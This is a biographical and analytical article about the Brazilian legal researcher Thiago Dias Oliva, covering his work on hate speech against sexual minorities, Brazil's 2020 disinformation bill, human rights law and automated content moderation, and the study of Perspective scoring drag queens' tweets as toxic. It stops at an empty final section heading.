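# Thiago Dias Oliva, legal researcher on freedom of expression and automated content moderation

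## Education and career

Thiago Dias Oliva is a Brazilian legal researcher who writes about freedom of expression and the software that internet platforms use to moderate posts. He studied law at the University of São Paulo and later headed research on freedom of expression at InternetLab, a São Paulo non-profit that studies law, human rights and digital technology. Other writers cite him mostly for an article he wrote with Dennys Antonialli and Alessandra Gomes. They tested Perspective, a machine-learning tool from Google's Jigsaw unit that estimates how likely readers are to find a comment toxic, and found that Perspective scored many drag queens' Twitter accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists.

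### Content moderation

Content moderation means the rules and procedures by which an online platform removes, hides, labels or demotes users' posts. Removal takes a post down for everyone. Hiding keeps it on the platform but out of sight, for instance behind a warning that readers must click through. A label leaves the post in view with a note attached, such as a link to a fact-check. Demotion only reduces how often the platform shows the post to other people, so an author can lose most of their audience without learning why.

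The University of Haifa's undated speaker page, *Thiago Dias Oliva*, includes a talk abstract in which Oliva gave a short history of content moderation. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects platforms in the United States from liability for what their users publish, and under that protection Facebook, Twitter and YouTube let people publish almost anything. As the volume of content grew, so did defamation, hate speech, false news, copyright infringement and the sharing of intimate images without consent. Public authorities in many countries then pushed the companies to moderate more. The companies rewrote their terms of use, improved their detection of illegal material, hired more moderators and, because the workload was so large, began to automate moderation.

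Automated content moderation uses software to find content, decide what to do with it, or both. Human reviewers can catch the software's mistakes if it only flags posts, but not if it deletes them on its own. When Oliva wrote the abstract, Facebook and YouTube already used hash matching to detect copyrighted works, terrorist propaganda and non-consensual intimate images. Hash matching finds copies of known images or videos by comparing digital fingerprints. Tools for removing text were still in development. Oliva acknowledged that such software removes material very effectively, but he was concerned that it may fail to account for context and so take down speech that has real value to the public.

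### Degrees, grants and prizes

The fullest account of Oliva's education is a Spanish-language biography on the Observatorio Legislativo CELE, which tracks speech legislation and belongs to CELE, a free-expression research centre at the University of Palermo in Argentina. Contributors usually supply such biographies themselves, so some of what follows probably relies on Oliva's own account.

According to the CELE biography, he graduated in law, a first degree in Brazil, from the University of São Paulo in 2011. In 2010 and 2011 he also earned a certificate in German law at Ludwig-Maximilians-Universität in Munich, on a grant from the German Academic Exchange Service (DAAD). The University of Haifa page attaches the DAAD grant to his master's degree instead. The CELE version is more believable because it links the grant to a specific course at a German university, and because a Brazilian funder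 was paying for the master's. The Haifa biography mentions both grants in one sentence about the master's, and whoever shortened it may have combined them by mistake. He may have had a second German grant, but nothing else points to one.

The Brazilian funder was FAPESP, the public research foundation of the state of São Paulo, which funds research projects and scholarships for students who propose them. FAPESP's published entry for Oliva's scholarship, *Hate speech against sexual minorities*, lists the grant number as 12/04676-6 and the dates as 1 September 2012 to 30 June 2014. The principal investigator is Paulo Borba Casella, a professor of international law at the university. The supervisor normally holds that role on a FAPESP student scholarship, so Casella very likely supervised the dissertation.

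The project concerned the limits of free expression in Brazil when speech attacks sexual minorities. The scholarship ended in 2014, and Oliva's dissertation on the project and his master's degree in human rights both date from 2015. The Brazilian publisher Juruá published a book with almost the same title that year.

Oliva won two academic prizes in this period, and his CELE biography is the only source for either. In 2012 he won the award for best academic work in the first national contest for academic studies organised by the UN refugee agency (UNHCR) and the Cátedra Sérgio Vieira de Mello, a programme through which the agency works with Brazilian universities on teaching and research about refugees. In 2013 he won the postgraduate category of the third essay contest held by the European Union's delegation in Brazil. The biography does not give the titles of the winning papers. Neither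 contest was about the field he later joined, so the prizes are better evidence of his promise as a student of international law than of any standing in that field.

After his master's, he stayed at the same faculty for a doctorate in international law. The CELE and Haifa biographies describe him as a doctoral student while he was working at InternetLab.

### InternetLab

InternetLab opened in São Paulo in 2014, when Oliva was well into his master's. In its 2020 annual report, *Relatório Anual 2020*, the centre said its purpose was to produce knowledge about how new technologies affect fundamental rights, and to use it to support public awareness, policy and law. It does not work as a consultancy or law firm, and it accepts commissions only where they fit its research. Francisco Brito Cruz and Mariana Valente directed it in 2020, with a small staff of coordinators, researchers and interns.

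The research fell into five areas:

- privacy and surveillance
- freedom of expression
- information and politics, which covers disinformation and election campaigns
- inequalities and identities, which includes online hate speech against women and discrimination by algorithms
- culture and knowledge, the newest, which deals largely with copyright and access to cultural works

Oliva's area at InternetLab was freedom of expression. In 2020 the area's staff maintained Dissenso, a website with a library of Brazilian court decisions on online speech, and analysed Brazilian cases for a global database at Columbia University. For CELE, they surveyed federal laws and bills that could affect free expression. They also sent a comment to the Oversight Board, the body Facebook created to review its moderation decisions, on the first Brazilian case the board decided. InternetLab credits most of this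 work to the area rather than to individuals, so it is unclear how much Oliva did himself. He co-wrote the study of drag queens' tweets, which was part of the same programme. Gomes, one of his two co-authors, was the centre's technology fellow.

The centre's money matters here because some of it came from companies whose conduct it studies. InternetLab broke down its 2020 funding by type of source:

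| Source of funds, 2020 | Share |
|---|---|
| Foundations and non-profit organisations | 70.5% |
| Private sector | 19.7% |
| Funding agencies | 9.8% |

InternetLab's funders in the year the Perspective article came out included the Ford Foundation, Luminate, the Open Society Foundations, Google, Facebook and WhatsApp. The funding breakdown gives no figures for individual companies. Google's parent company, Alphabet, also owns Jigsaw, whose product the article criticised.

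In 2020 InternetLab put its rules on funders in writing. They forbid funding that would require party-political activity or that a reasonable person could see as favouring private interests over the public interest. Staff can check a proposed grant against these criteria before accepting it. For large grants the check is compulsory and must include the fiscal council, whose members come from outside the association. Outsiders cannot easily judge how strictly InternetLab applies its own rules. In at least one case, the Perspective article, Google's support did not stop the centre's researchers from publishing an unwelcome result about a Google tool. This does not show whether corporate money influenced the centre's choice of topics.

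InternetLab's website now lists Google and Meta (formerly Facebook) among its former funders, along with TikTok and the Open Society Foundations. WhatsApp, which Meta owns, was still funding InternetLab projects in 2025.

### His post and its dates

Oliva was one of several area coordinators at InternetLab, under its two directors, according to the staff list in the centre's annual report. Sources differ slightly on his title. Observatorio Legislativo CELE calls him coordinator of research on freedom of expression and the University of Haifa calls him head of it, which are two translations of the same title. The podcast Decoding Hate introduces him as former head of research at InternetLab, though he did not direct all of the centre's work.

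No public record gives the month or year in which he joined, but the Haifa abstract suggests a rough latest date. In it Oliva, already head of his area, says he plans to do a legal study of automated removal, and his 2020 article in the *Human Rights Law Review* reads like the finished version. If so, he held the post some time before that article appeared, given how long legal journals take to publish.

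Artur Pericles most likely took over from Oliva as InternetLab's coordinator of freedom of expression during 2020, or at the latest by the time the centre finished its report on that year, though the two may have shared the job for a while. Both are listed as coordinators of freedom of expression among the people who worked there in 2020, but the imprint at the back of the report, which credits the research coordinators behind it, includes only Pericles. The imprint also differs from the staff list in two other areas. It leaves out the coordinators Natália Néris and Nathalie Fragoso, and it credits Bárbara Simão, who is not on the 2020 list, as a coordinator. It therefore seems to reflect a slightly later line-up, probably that of 2021. The directors also wrote in their opening letter that 2020 had brought intense renewal of the team.

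In *Not Bias, Not For Us?*, the fourth episode of the podcast Decoding Hate, Oliva explains how platforms use machine learning to moderate content and the risks this poses to marginalised groups, including gay and transgender people. The episode's web page is undated, but its recommended reading includes both of his 2020 articles, so the episode probably came out after them, in late 2020 or later. By then he had left InternetLab and was still a doctoral candidate.

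There the trail stops. No reliable public source shows what post he took next, who supervised the doctorate, or whether he finished it.

### Publications and talks

- 2015: *O discurso de ódio contra as minorias sexuais...*, master's dissertation, University of São Paulo
- 2015: *Minorias sexuais e os limites da liberdade de expressão no Brasil*, Juruá
- 2020: "Content Moderation Technologies", *Human Rights Law Review*
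- 2020: "Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?", with Dennys Antonialli and Alessandra Gomes, *Sexuality & Culture*
- 2020 or later: article on Brazilian bills against disinformation, Observatorio Legislativo CELE
- Undated, probably before 2020: talk on automated content removal, University of Haifa
- Undated, probably late 2020 or after: "Not Bias, Not For Us?", podcast interview, Decoding Hate

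## Work on Brazilian speech law

Before he turned to moderation software, Oliva studied how far Brazil may limit speech that attacks sexual minorities, a question of constitutional and criminal law. He returned to Brazilian law in 2020, when Congress was rushing to pass a bill against disinformation. The Supreme Court has since changed the law on both subjects.

### Hate speech against sexual minorities

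Oliva's 2015 book, *Minorias sexuais e os limites da liberdade de expressão no Brasil* ("Sexual minorities and the limits of freedom of expression in Brazil"), is almost certainly the published version of his master's dissertation. Two short texts outline the argument: the abstract of the research project, published by FAPESP, and the dissertation's definition of hate speech, which Pereira (2024) quotes in full in *A institucionalização dos discursos de ódio e antidemocráticos*. Pereira dates the dissertation to 2014 and FAPESP dates it to 2015, perhaps because Oliva finished the text in one year and received the degree in the next.

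The abstract is a research plan, so it gives his question and his reasons for asking it but no conclusions. He treated hate speech as a kind of violence that people overlook because it involves no physical attack. He argued that it spreads social exclusion, which keeps inequality in place. He singled out politicians and, above all, religious leaders, who he said had firmly opposed full recognition of LGBT rights. In his view, their statements swayed Brazilian public opinion and so made those rights harder to win. Their effect on public opinion is an empirical question that legal materials alone cannot settle.

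Oliva planned to compare Brazil's limits on expression with international human rights law. His abstract names no treaty or judgment, but two treaties that bind Brazil are directly relevant. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights obliges states to prohibit advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that incites discrimination, hostility or violence. The American Convention on Human Rights has a similar clause about incitement to violence. Neither mentions sexual orientation, so a lawyer would have to argue that they protect gay and transgender people.

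Brazilian statutes had the same gap. The 1989 racism law punished practising or inciting discrimination on grounds of race, colour, ethnicity, religion or national origin, but did not cover sexual orientation. So in August 2014 a Supreme Court panel refused to open a criminal case over a tweet about gay people by Marco Feliciano, an evangelical pastor and federal deputy who had chaired the lower house's human rights committee. An anti-discrimination bill had by then been in Congress for eight years, as Macedo (2014) noted in a student thesis.

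Victims had other remedies. Brazil's criminal code punishes attacks on a person's honour, but that is little help when the target is gay people in general. Civil courts could award damages for attacks on a whole group. Pereira cites a 2015 judgment in which a Rio de Janeiro court ordered Jair Bolsonaro, then a federal deputy, to pay into a public fund over discriminatory remarks about LGBT people.

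Those who wanted to make homophobia a crime could also cite a 2003 Supreme Court decision upholding the conviction of Siegfried Ellwanger, a publisher of antisemitic books. The judges treated racism as a social idea because there are no biologically separate human races, and they held that freedom of expression did not protect Ellwanger's incitement. Marchini (2019) used the case to argue that criminalising homophobia was compatible with freedom of expression.

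#### Where he drew the line

The definition that Pereira quotes is the best evidence of where Oliva drew the line between protected speech and hate speech. It has four parts:

- the speech is extreme
- it rests on abstract, negative and subjective ideas about a minority
- it aims, directly or indirectly, to reaffirm the minority's subordinate place in society
- it does so through intimidation and by promoting intolerance

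Under this definition, whether speech counts as hate speech depends heavily on the target group's position in society. A crude insult to heterosexual people would not count, because it does not reaffirm a hierarchy that subordinates them. The speaker does not have to call for violence, so the definition is broader than the treaty clauses, which require incitement. It also fits his view that the main harm of hate speech is exclusion.

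A law on this model could deter people from stating religious or political opinions. This objection is serious for Oliva because the speakers who worried him were clergy and politicians, and free-speech law usually gives their views on morals and legislation the strongest protection. A pastor who preaches that homosexuality is a sin, or a deputy who campaigns against same-sex marriage, arguably reaffirms a hierarchy "indirectly". If that is enough, the definition covers one side of a current political debate. If the words "extreme" and "intimidation" are strict requirements, the pastor and the deputy probably fall outside the definition, but so does much of the speech that Oliva complains about in the abstract. The definition allows either reading, and Oliva does not answer the objection in the abstract.

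#### The 2019 ruling

On 13 June 2019 the Supreme Court held that Congress had breached the Constitution by failing to criminalise homophobia and transphobia. Until Congress passes a law doing so, courts must treat both as forms of racism under the 1989 statute, which carries one to three years in prison for the basic offence. The majority relied on the social idea of racism used in the Ellwanger case.

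The court answered the religious objection by holding that believers and clergy may preach and teach what their scriptures say about sexuality, in public or in private, unless they incite discrimination, hostility or violence against people because of their sexual orientation or gender identity. This test is close to the wording of the International Covenant and looks narrower than Oliva's definition. It protects a pastor who only calls homosexuality a sin. Other cases are harder, for example a sermon that urges listeners to shun gay people without mentioning violence. Araújo (2024), in *Liberdade religiosa e homotransfobia*, was still asking when an expression of faith becomes hate speech.

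Critics of the ruling also object that a court cannot create a crime, because Brazil's Constitution requires a prior law. Two of the three dissenting judges accepted that Congress had failed in its duty but held that only Congress could correct the failure. Lucas Gaspar took up this criticism at Oliva's old law faculty in *Queer Racism*, a FAPESP master's project begun in 2023 that tests the decision against the constitutional principles of criminal law.

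The ruling still governs, and the court has extended it. In August 2023 it held that a homophobic insult to an individual counts as a racial insult, which closed a gap some lower courts had left. *Nota Técnica PFDC nº 18/2024* (2024), from the federal prosecutors of the Ministério Público Federal, supports a further Supreme Court decision to take law books with homophobic and misogynistic content out of circulation. Congress had still not created a specific offence when Pereira wrote in 2024.

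### The disinformation bill of 2020

According to Farias, Damasceno and Juliotti in *PL das fake news*, disinformation first became a major subject in Congress in 2018, after reports that people had used bots and paid promotion to smear opponents and sway the election. Congress set up a joint inquiry, which suspended its work in March 2020. Disinformation became a major subject again during the Covid-19 pandemic. In *Framing disinformation through legislation*, Anastácio (2024) analysed 62 bills that members of the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, introduced between 2019 and 2022. Parties opposed to Bolsonaro, then president, tended to propose criminal penalties for false information about health or from the government.

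InternetLab surveyed Brazilian speech legislation for CELE, covering 2019 and 2020, as part of an observatory that also covers other Latin American countries. Oliva co-wrote one commentary from this work, *The Brazilian Congress approach to disinformation and platform regulation*, with Heloisa Massaro, InternetLab's head of research on information and politics. They wrote it in June 2020, days before a possible Senate vote, while Oliva was still head of research on freedom of expression. The views are their own and may not match InternetLab's institutional position on the bill.

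They wrote about bill 2630 of 2020, which Brazilians call the "fake news bill". Members of Congress kept circulating rival drafts of it. The first drafts would have made platforms ban "inauthentic accounts", unlabeled bots, and networks of bots coordinated for political or financial gain. These drafts also defined disinformation so loosely that, in the authors' view, platforms might remove too much. At one point legislators discussed reputation rankings that would affect how visible a post was.

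#### The court-order rule

Oliva and Massaro's first objection was that most drafts clashed with the Marco Civil, Brazil's 2014 internet law. Under that law, a politician who found a defamatory post about herself could ask the platform to delete it, but the platform could refuse without becoming liable. She would then have to go to court, and the platform would become liable for the damage only if it disobeyed a judge's order to remove the post. The law made an exception for intimate images shared without consent, where a platform could become liable for ignoring a notice from the victim.

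The rule is meant to remove an incentive to censor. A company that may be liable for a post as soon as someone complains will delete lawful posts too, because it gains little from keeping them and lawsuits are expensive. The drafts would have threatened platforms with heavy fines unless they banned whole categories of accounts and content, with no judge involved. Oliva and Massaro compared conditional immunity to President Trump's executive order of 28 May 2020, which sought to narrow the protection American platforms have.

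Supporters of the bill had a fair reply about bots. The Marco Civil rule concerns liability for what a particular post says, whereas a duty to label automated accounts concerns how an account behaves, and a platform can often label them without judging whether any post is true. The reply is weaker for "inauthentic" accounts, since a pseudonym can look much like a fake identity, and it fails for a duty to remove "disinformation".

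#### Privacy and new crimes

Some drafts required messaging services to record who had first sent a message and to keep the data for up to a year. Oliva and Massaro accepted that this might be technically feasible but opposed it because the services would have to collect data on a huge scale, which could expose journalists' sources and help a government persecute its opponents.

Several drafts would also have required platforms to collect identity documents and proof of address before anyone could open an account. A later version would have required mobile numbers instead, and platforms would have had to suspend an account once the phone company disabled its number. The authors warned that identity checks would create difficulties for people who use pseudonyms and for transgender people who use a social name (the name they go by rather than the one on their documents).

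The newest drafts added criminal offences that Oliva and Massaro thought were so broad that people could face prosecution for sharing false content in good faith. One draft would have punished the sharing of manipulated political advertising that degraded or ridiculed a candidate, and the candidate who benefited could have been barred from standing or even removed from office. Oliva and Massaro also accused the drafters of confusing defamation, disinformation and hate speech. This criticism is consistent with Oliva's earlier work, which treats hate speech as an attack on a minority's standing. Defamation injures a particular person's reputation, and disinformation is defined by its falsehood. He had wanted the law to suppress hate speech, so his objection in 2020 was to carelessly drafted offences, not to all limits on speech.

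The article offers no alternative bill. It welcomes the transparency duties and free-speech guarantees in some drafts, and calls the exclusion of civil society, academics and industry the effort's main flaw. Google and Facebook, which helped to fund InternetLab, stood to gain from keeping the court-order rule, but the objections about pseudonyms and journalists' sources protect users far more than companies.

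#### What became of the bill and the rule

The Senate passed the bill on 30 June 2020, by 44 votes to 32. It still required messaging services to keep records of mass-forwarded messages, but for three months, and only for messages that had reached more than a thousand people. Orlando Silva, the deputy in charge of the bill in the Chamber of Deputies, rewrote it, and in April 2023 the Chamber agreed to fast-track the new version. On 2 May, the day of the planned vote, Silva asked to take it off the agenda because he lacked the votes to overcome opposition from technology companies and conservative deputies. In April 2024 the Chamber's president, Arthur Lira, announced that a working group would draft a new text. Bills on disinformation were still before Congress in November 2025, when *Las noticias falsas y la lucha contra la desinformacion medioambiental* (2025) examined their bearing on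 the environment.

The Supreme Court did not wait for Congress. On 26 June 2025 it ruled, by eight votes to three, that the court-order rule was partly unconstitutional because it gave too little protection to fundamental rights and democracy. The judges replaced it with several rules, which apply until Congress legislates:

| Content or service | When a platform becomes liable |
|---|---|
| Defamation and other offences against honour | If it disobeys a court order, as before |
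| Private messaging and email | If it disobeys a court order, as before |
| Most other unlawful content, and accounts reported as inauthentic | If it fails to act after a notice |
| Paid advertising, promoted posts and artificial distribution by bots | The court presumes liability, even without a notice, unless the platform shows that it acted diligently and in reasonable time |
| Listed grave offences, such as terrorism and child sexual abuse material | If it systemically fails to prevent or remove such content |

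The ruling undid much of what Oliva and Massaro had defended, since a notice is now often enough to make a platform liable without a court order. The court kept the older rule for two things that mattered to them, private messages and posts that criticize politicians. It also ordered platforms to publish annual transparency reports, a kind of duty Oliva and Massaro had welcomed.

The list of grave offences includes incitement to discrimination because of sexuality or gender identity, which is a crime in Brazil only because of the 2019 ruling. A platform has to show that it takes adequate measures against such content across its whole service, and a single post does not make it liable under this heading.

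## The 2020 article on moderation technology and human rights

Liability rules like Brazil's influence how readily a platform deletes posts. In these years, Oliva also studied the software that does much of the deleting, analyzing it under international human rights law rather than Brazilian statutes.

### From the Haifa talk to the article

Oliva presented an early version of the article at the University of Haifa, most likely on 28 or 29 November 2018. His undated speaker page is on the website of the university's Center for Cyber Law & Policy, which co-hosted a conference on the law and ethics of artificial intelligence that week. *Conference shows potential of European AI research* (2018), a press release from the Berlin internet institute HIIG, reports that young researchers presented their projects there between 28 and 30 November. Lutz, who took part, writes in *Artificial Intelligence*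 that the conference was on the first two days and a meeting of the organising network was on the third. Heldt lectured there on software that screens files before publication (*Upload-Filters*, 2018), so Oliva's topic would have suited the programme. Oliva's name does not appear in any of these accounts, and he may have spoken at Haifa on another occasion.

The finished article, *Content Moderation Technologies*, runs to 34 pages in the December 2020 issue of the Human Rights Law Review, and the journal's editors marked it as their choice for that issue. In the talk, Oliva had asked how automated removal might affect freedom of expression and access to information. In the article he added diversity online, and his findings also mention equality. The addition matters legally because if a filter's mistakes fall mostly on one group, that group has a complaint of discrimination as well as a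 loss of speech.

### Hash matching

In *Algorithmic content moderation*, Gorwa, Binns and Katzenbach divide moderation software into tools that match known material and tools that make predictions about new material. Oliva had made much the same distinction at Haifa.

Matching works in four steps:

1. A person decides that an image or video breaks the rules.
2. Software turns the file into a short code, the hash, and the platform stores the code in a database.
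3. The software computes a hash for every new upload.
4. If the new hash is close enough to a stored one, the platform blocks the upload, deletes it or sends it to a reviewer.

Platforms need to find "close enough" matches because people re-save, shrink and recolour files. An ordinary cryptographic hash changes completely if one pixel changes, so platforms use perceptual hashes, which stay similar when pictures look similar. According to *Perceptual hashing technology*, a report by the British communications regulator Ofcom, most perceptual hash functions begin by converting the image to greyscale and reducing its resolution. One simple version shrinks the picture to eight rows of nine pixels and records whether each pixel is brighter than its right-hand neighbour, which gives 64 ones and zeros. The software then counts the positions at which two hashes differ. A platform that accepts up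 to ten differences will catch more altered copies than one that accepts two, but it will also produce more false matches.

People can defeat matching by cropping or re-editing a file. After the Christchurch mosque shootings in March 2019, Facebook said it had removed 1.5 million copies of the attacker's video in a day and blocked 1.2 million of them at upload, which means the other 300,000 were posted before they were removed.

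The opposite mistake usually starts when a person wrongly adds an image to a database of banned images. Facebook once added a cartoon criticising police violence in Colombia to its database, and its software then removed the cartoon wherever people had posted it. Of the 215 users who appealed, 98% won, yet the cartoon stayed in the database until the Oversight Board took up the case. Many platforms also share databases, so a bad entry can spread well beyond one company. *Common Automation Models*, a guide from TSPA, a professional association for moderation staff, names two outside bodies that maintain shared databases, one for child abuse and one for terrorism.

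### Classifying new text

To build a classifier, developers collect many posts and pay people to label them, for example as hateful or acceptable. They then train the software to reproduce most of those labels from patterns in the words. The classifier can then score new posts that nobody has reviewed, and the platform acts on those that score above a threshold it chooses. Lowering the threshold leaves less abuse online but deletes more innocent posts, and no threshold eliminates both errors.

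Context matters more here than in matching, where a person has already looked at the same file. That earlier review is nearly always enough for child abuse images, since, as TSPA points out, there is effectively no context in which a platform would allow them. Terrorist propaganda is less simple, because a journalist may post a clip to report on it. With text, the problem is constant. "I'm going to kill you" can be a threat or a reply to a friend who has spoiled the end of a film, and it may be impossible to tell which from the sentence alone. CDT (2021), an American digital-rights group, added that automated tools that do well in controlled settings repeatedly fail on material unlike anything in their training.

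Oliva based the article on the reported performance of these technologies, and companies' figures from that time can be mistaken for measures of accuracy. Facebook said that in early 2018 its software found 38% of the hate speech the company acted on before any user had complained. By the third quarter of 2020 the share was about 95%. These percentages show how often the software found a post before users reported it, not whether it judged the post correctly. If the software deletes a harmless joke that nobody has reported, the mistake raises the percentage.

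Even a correct accuracy figure can mislead when most posts are harmless. Suppose 10,000 posts in a million are hateful, and a classifier catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It classifies about 95% of all posts correctly, but it flags 9,000 hateful posts and 49,500 acceptable ones. If the platform deletes every flagged post, more than five in six deletions are wrong.

### From states to companies

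The main rule on speech in international human rights law is Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. It protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information and ideas of all kinds, so a wrongful deletion harms readers as well as the author. A state may restrict this freedom only under a three-part test:

- The law must provide for the restriction, clearly enough for people to know in advance what they may not say.
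- The restriction must serve a legitimate aim. The Covenant lists the rights and reputations of others, national security, public order, and public health or morals.
- It must be necessary and proportionate, so a state may not use a harsh measure where a milder one would work.

Whoever restricts the speech has to show that the restriction passes.

Facebook has not signed the Covenant. The link to companies is the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Under these principles states must protect human rights, companies should respect them, and people whose rights suffer should have a remedy. The principles do not bind companies. In Tech Policy Press' *The limits of international human rights law in content moderation*, the international lawyer Stefania Di Stefano reads them as making the treaties a list of the rights that businesses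 should respect. David Kaye, then the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of expression, went further in 2018 and proposed that platforms write human rights standards directly into their terms of service. evelyn douek (2021), in *The Limits of International Law in Content Moderation*, credits him with the first comprehensive case for the idea. (She spells her name without capitals.)

Part of the test has to change when it is applied to platforms instead of states. Platforms don't make laws, so "provided by law" has to become something like "provided by clear published rules". Companies are also free to restrict speech in ways that governments are not. A knitting site, for example, may ban political argument altogether. *What we can and cannot expect from the exercise of public functions* warns against applying the test to companies without accounting for such differences, and argues that the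 duty to secure human rights falls primarily on states. The warning is sound, but it affects Oliva less than Kaye, because Kaye wanted to change what platforms forbid, while much of what worried Oliva would also be an error under the platform's own rules.

Oliva concluded that because the software still failed to understand context, it could search and sort content but should not make decisions that directly affect users' expression without a person taking part. Other writers of the time held similar views. *Confronting Abusive Language Online* (2020) called it essential that users can appeal to a human, and Alkiviadou, in *Artificial Intelligence and Online Hate Speech Moderation*, argued against leaving automated tools to handle hate speech unattended. An appeal is a weaker safeguard than the one Oliva's wording suggests, because it comes after the deletion and may succeed too late to help,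 for example if the deleted post gave the meeting point for a protest the next day.

Read literally, his conclusion is too broad. It would stop a platform from automatically deleting a known child abuse image, although his reason, the missing context, hardly applies there. It also leaves open how much a human has to do. A reviewer who has ten seconds per post and sees the automated decision on the screen may just accept it.

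### A filter and a reclaimed slur

Suppose a platform bans slurs but lets people use them about themselves. A lesbian captions a photo from a Pride march "proud dyke", and a filter deletes the post within a second.

On legality, the published rule may be clear, but the filter applied a different one, without the exception, so the user lost her post despite following the rule she could read. *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* (2024) adds a deeper problem it calls predictive multiplicity, in which several models can be equally accurate overall and still disagree about particular posts. Whether her caption stays up may then depend on which model the company happened to install, which she could not have learned from any rule.

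The aim is legitimate, since the ban protects gay people, among others, from abuse. But the deletion fails the necessity test because it protects nobody from abuse and the platform had milder options, such as holding the case for a reviewer or asking the author what she meant.

A company could answer that it has to judge the filter as a whole, because if reviewers checked every slur, real abuse would stay up for hours, and its targets have rights too. This is a serious argument, and it may justify automatically hiding a flood of threats against one person until someone can look, but it does not justify permanent deletion without review. The company would also have to publish the filter's error rates for each group before anyone could tell whether the trade-off was proportionate.

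### Is human rights law the right standard?

The slur is a fairly easy case. douek argues that in many, if not most, difficult cases, human rights law does not settle what a platform should do. One of her examples is Holocaust denial. The UN Human Rights Committee says that states may not punish opinions about historical facts as such, while the European Court of Human Rights has repeatedly accepted convictions for denying the Holocaust. A platform could therefore cite respectable authority for either allowing or removing Holocaust denial.

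She suspects that companies adopted the language of human rights so readily because they give up little by doing so. Nobody can force them to comply, and outsiders rarely have the information to check whether they do. The companies may gain legitimacy they have not earned. Still, she calls her critique sympathetic and says the law can offer a common vocabulary and better process. Benesch (2020) argues in *But Facebook's Not a Country* that a single body of standards would help companies resist improper government demands and give users something to hold the companies to.

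Di Stefano (2025), in *International human rights law in content moderation and the risks of ‘misdiagnosing’*, replies that the critics exaggerate and that their complaints are not unique to platforms, since lawyers also argue about what "necessary" means when governments restrict speech. She argues that the law gives companies, users and regulators a shared language in which to state and contest reasons. She sees the law's awkward fit with companies as a sign that international law is changing, and draws on the practice of Meta and its Oversight Board.

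Her point about indeterminacy is right but incomplete, because a national court can end an argument with a binding order, whereas the Board's rulings bind Meta only on the posts in question, and Meta may decline its broader recommendations. A shared language of reasons also requires someone to give reasons, and users receive almost none when a filter deletes their post and sends a stock notice.

Oliva's conclusion holds up fairly well in this debate because it concerns procedure. Someone who is unsure what Article 19 requires for Holocaust denial can still think that a person should read the post. But douek's suspicion remains a problem for him, since a company could hire a few token reviewers and announce that it respects human rights.

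In January 2021, the Oversight Board took a position close to Oliva's in its first Brazilian case, on which InternetLab had commented. Instagram's software had missed the Portuguese words for "breast cancer" in the image of an awareness post and had deleted the post for nudity, although the rules allowed nudity for that purpose. The Board found that the mistake showed a lack of proper human oversight. LexTech Institute's *La modération de contenu automatisée et le droit à une décision humaine* discusses the ruling in relation to a possible right to a human decision.

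### Automated moderation in 2025 and 2026

Oliva's premise that software fails to understand context is no longer accurate without qualification. In August 2023 OpenAI proposed using GPT-4 for moderation, and *ChatGPT can you solve the content moderation dilemma* (2024) examined the proposal. A language model can read a platform's written policy, including its exceptions, along with the surrounding conversation. By 2026 such models handle irony, quotation and reclaimed slurs far better than the classifiers of 2020, though they can still miss context the platform does not provide, such as a long friendship between two users. Most platforms use ready-made models from a few developers, and protest and dissident speech is often scarce in the training data. In *Algorithmic Gatekeepers* (2025), the European non-profit law centre ECNL therefore fears that a handful of models will shape public debate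 on many sites at once.

Meta partly scaled back automated moderation in January 2025. It estimated that 10–20% of its removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes, and said it would use automatic detection mainly for illegal and severe violations and wait for user reports on the rest. It had also begun using language models as a second check before some removals. These changes address part of Oliva's complaint about wrongful deletion. But on the same day Meta loosened its hate speech rules, and it now lets users call gay and transgender people mentally ill, which is the kind of speech his 2015 book was about. In April 2025 the Oversight Board criticised Meta for announcing the changes hastily and asked it to examine whether less automated detection would hurt some countries more than others, especially those in crisis.

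The European Union's Digital Services Act now contains a version of his safeguard. Platforms must tell users when they used automation to restrict a post, and may not decide a user's complaint by automated means alone. Software can still make the first decision without human review.

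## The study of Perspective and drag queens' tweets

In his article on human rights law, Oliva relied on what companies and other researchers had reported about moderation software. He also helped test one tool directly in 2019. Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021) describe the test in *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?*, which the journal *Sexuality & Culture* published online in 2020 and in print in April 2021.

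### How Perspective scored a comment

Jigsaw, once called Google Ideas, built Perspective with Google's Counter Abuse Technology team and launched it in 2017. A website could send Perspective a comment and get back a score in about a tenth of a second, free of charge. Publishers including the *New York Times* and Vox Media used it. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), which reviews 241 papers that used or studied the tool, reports that it handled 500 million requests a day at its peak.

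Jigsaw trained Perspective, a classifier, on online comments that people had labelled as toxic or not. Under Jigsaw's public definition, a toxic comment had to be rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also likely to drive others out of the conversation. Hartmann and colleagues point out that the labellers' instructions were looser, because a comment could count as toxic if it was either rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, or likely to make people leave.

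The score, which ran from 0 to 1, or 0 to 100 percent, estimated how likely a comment was to be toxic, not how severe it was. Jigsaw adjusted the scores to a sample in which half the comments were toxic, a higher share than on any ordinary website. If the scores were perfectly accurate on that sample, four in five comments scored at 80 percent would be toxic. On a site where one comment in 20 is toxic, only about one in six comments with that score would be.

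### Mock impoliteness

People often insult their friends without meaning it, which the linguist Jonathan Culpeper calls mock impoliteness. The words are rude, but the context cancels their usual effect. Drag queens practise a form of it called "reading", in which they trade witty remarks about each other's faults. McKinnon, who studied drag queens' backstage talk in 2017, found that they valued reading because it helped them build "a thick skin" against a hostile world. Murray had described gay insulting as an art in 1979.

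Drawing on this work, Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes hypothesized that Perspective would probably mistake friendly insults for abuse, because it received only the text of a comment and not who wrote it or to whom. One of their examples is a tweet in which the drag queen Darienne Lake called a colleague "this bitch" while saying how proud she was to see her on *American Idol*.

Insults traded backstage may not work the same way on Twitter, because everyone backstage understands the practice, while a tweet also reaches strangers. In *Accounting for Offensive Speech as a Practice of Resistance*, Díaz, Amironesei and colleagues (2022) add that a newcomer to drag may mistake a read for malice. They still agree with the study's main point, that software which treats offensiveness as a property of words will miss what the words do for the people who exchange them. They worked at Google Research and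 DeepMind, so this was partly a criticism of their own employer's product.

### The tweets and their scores

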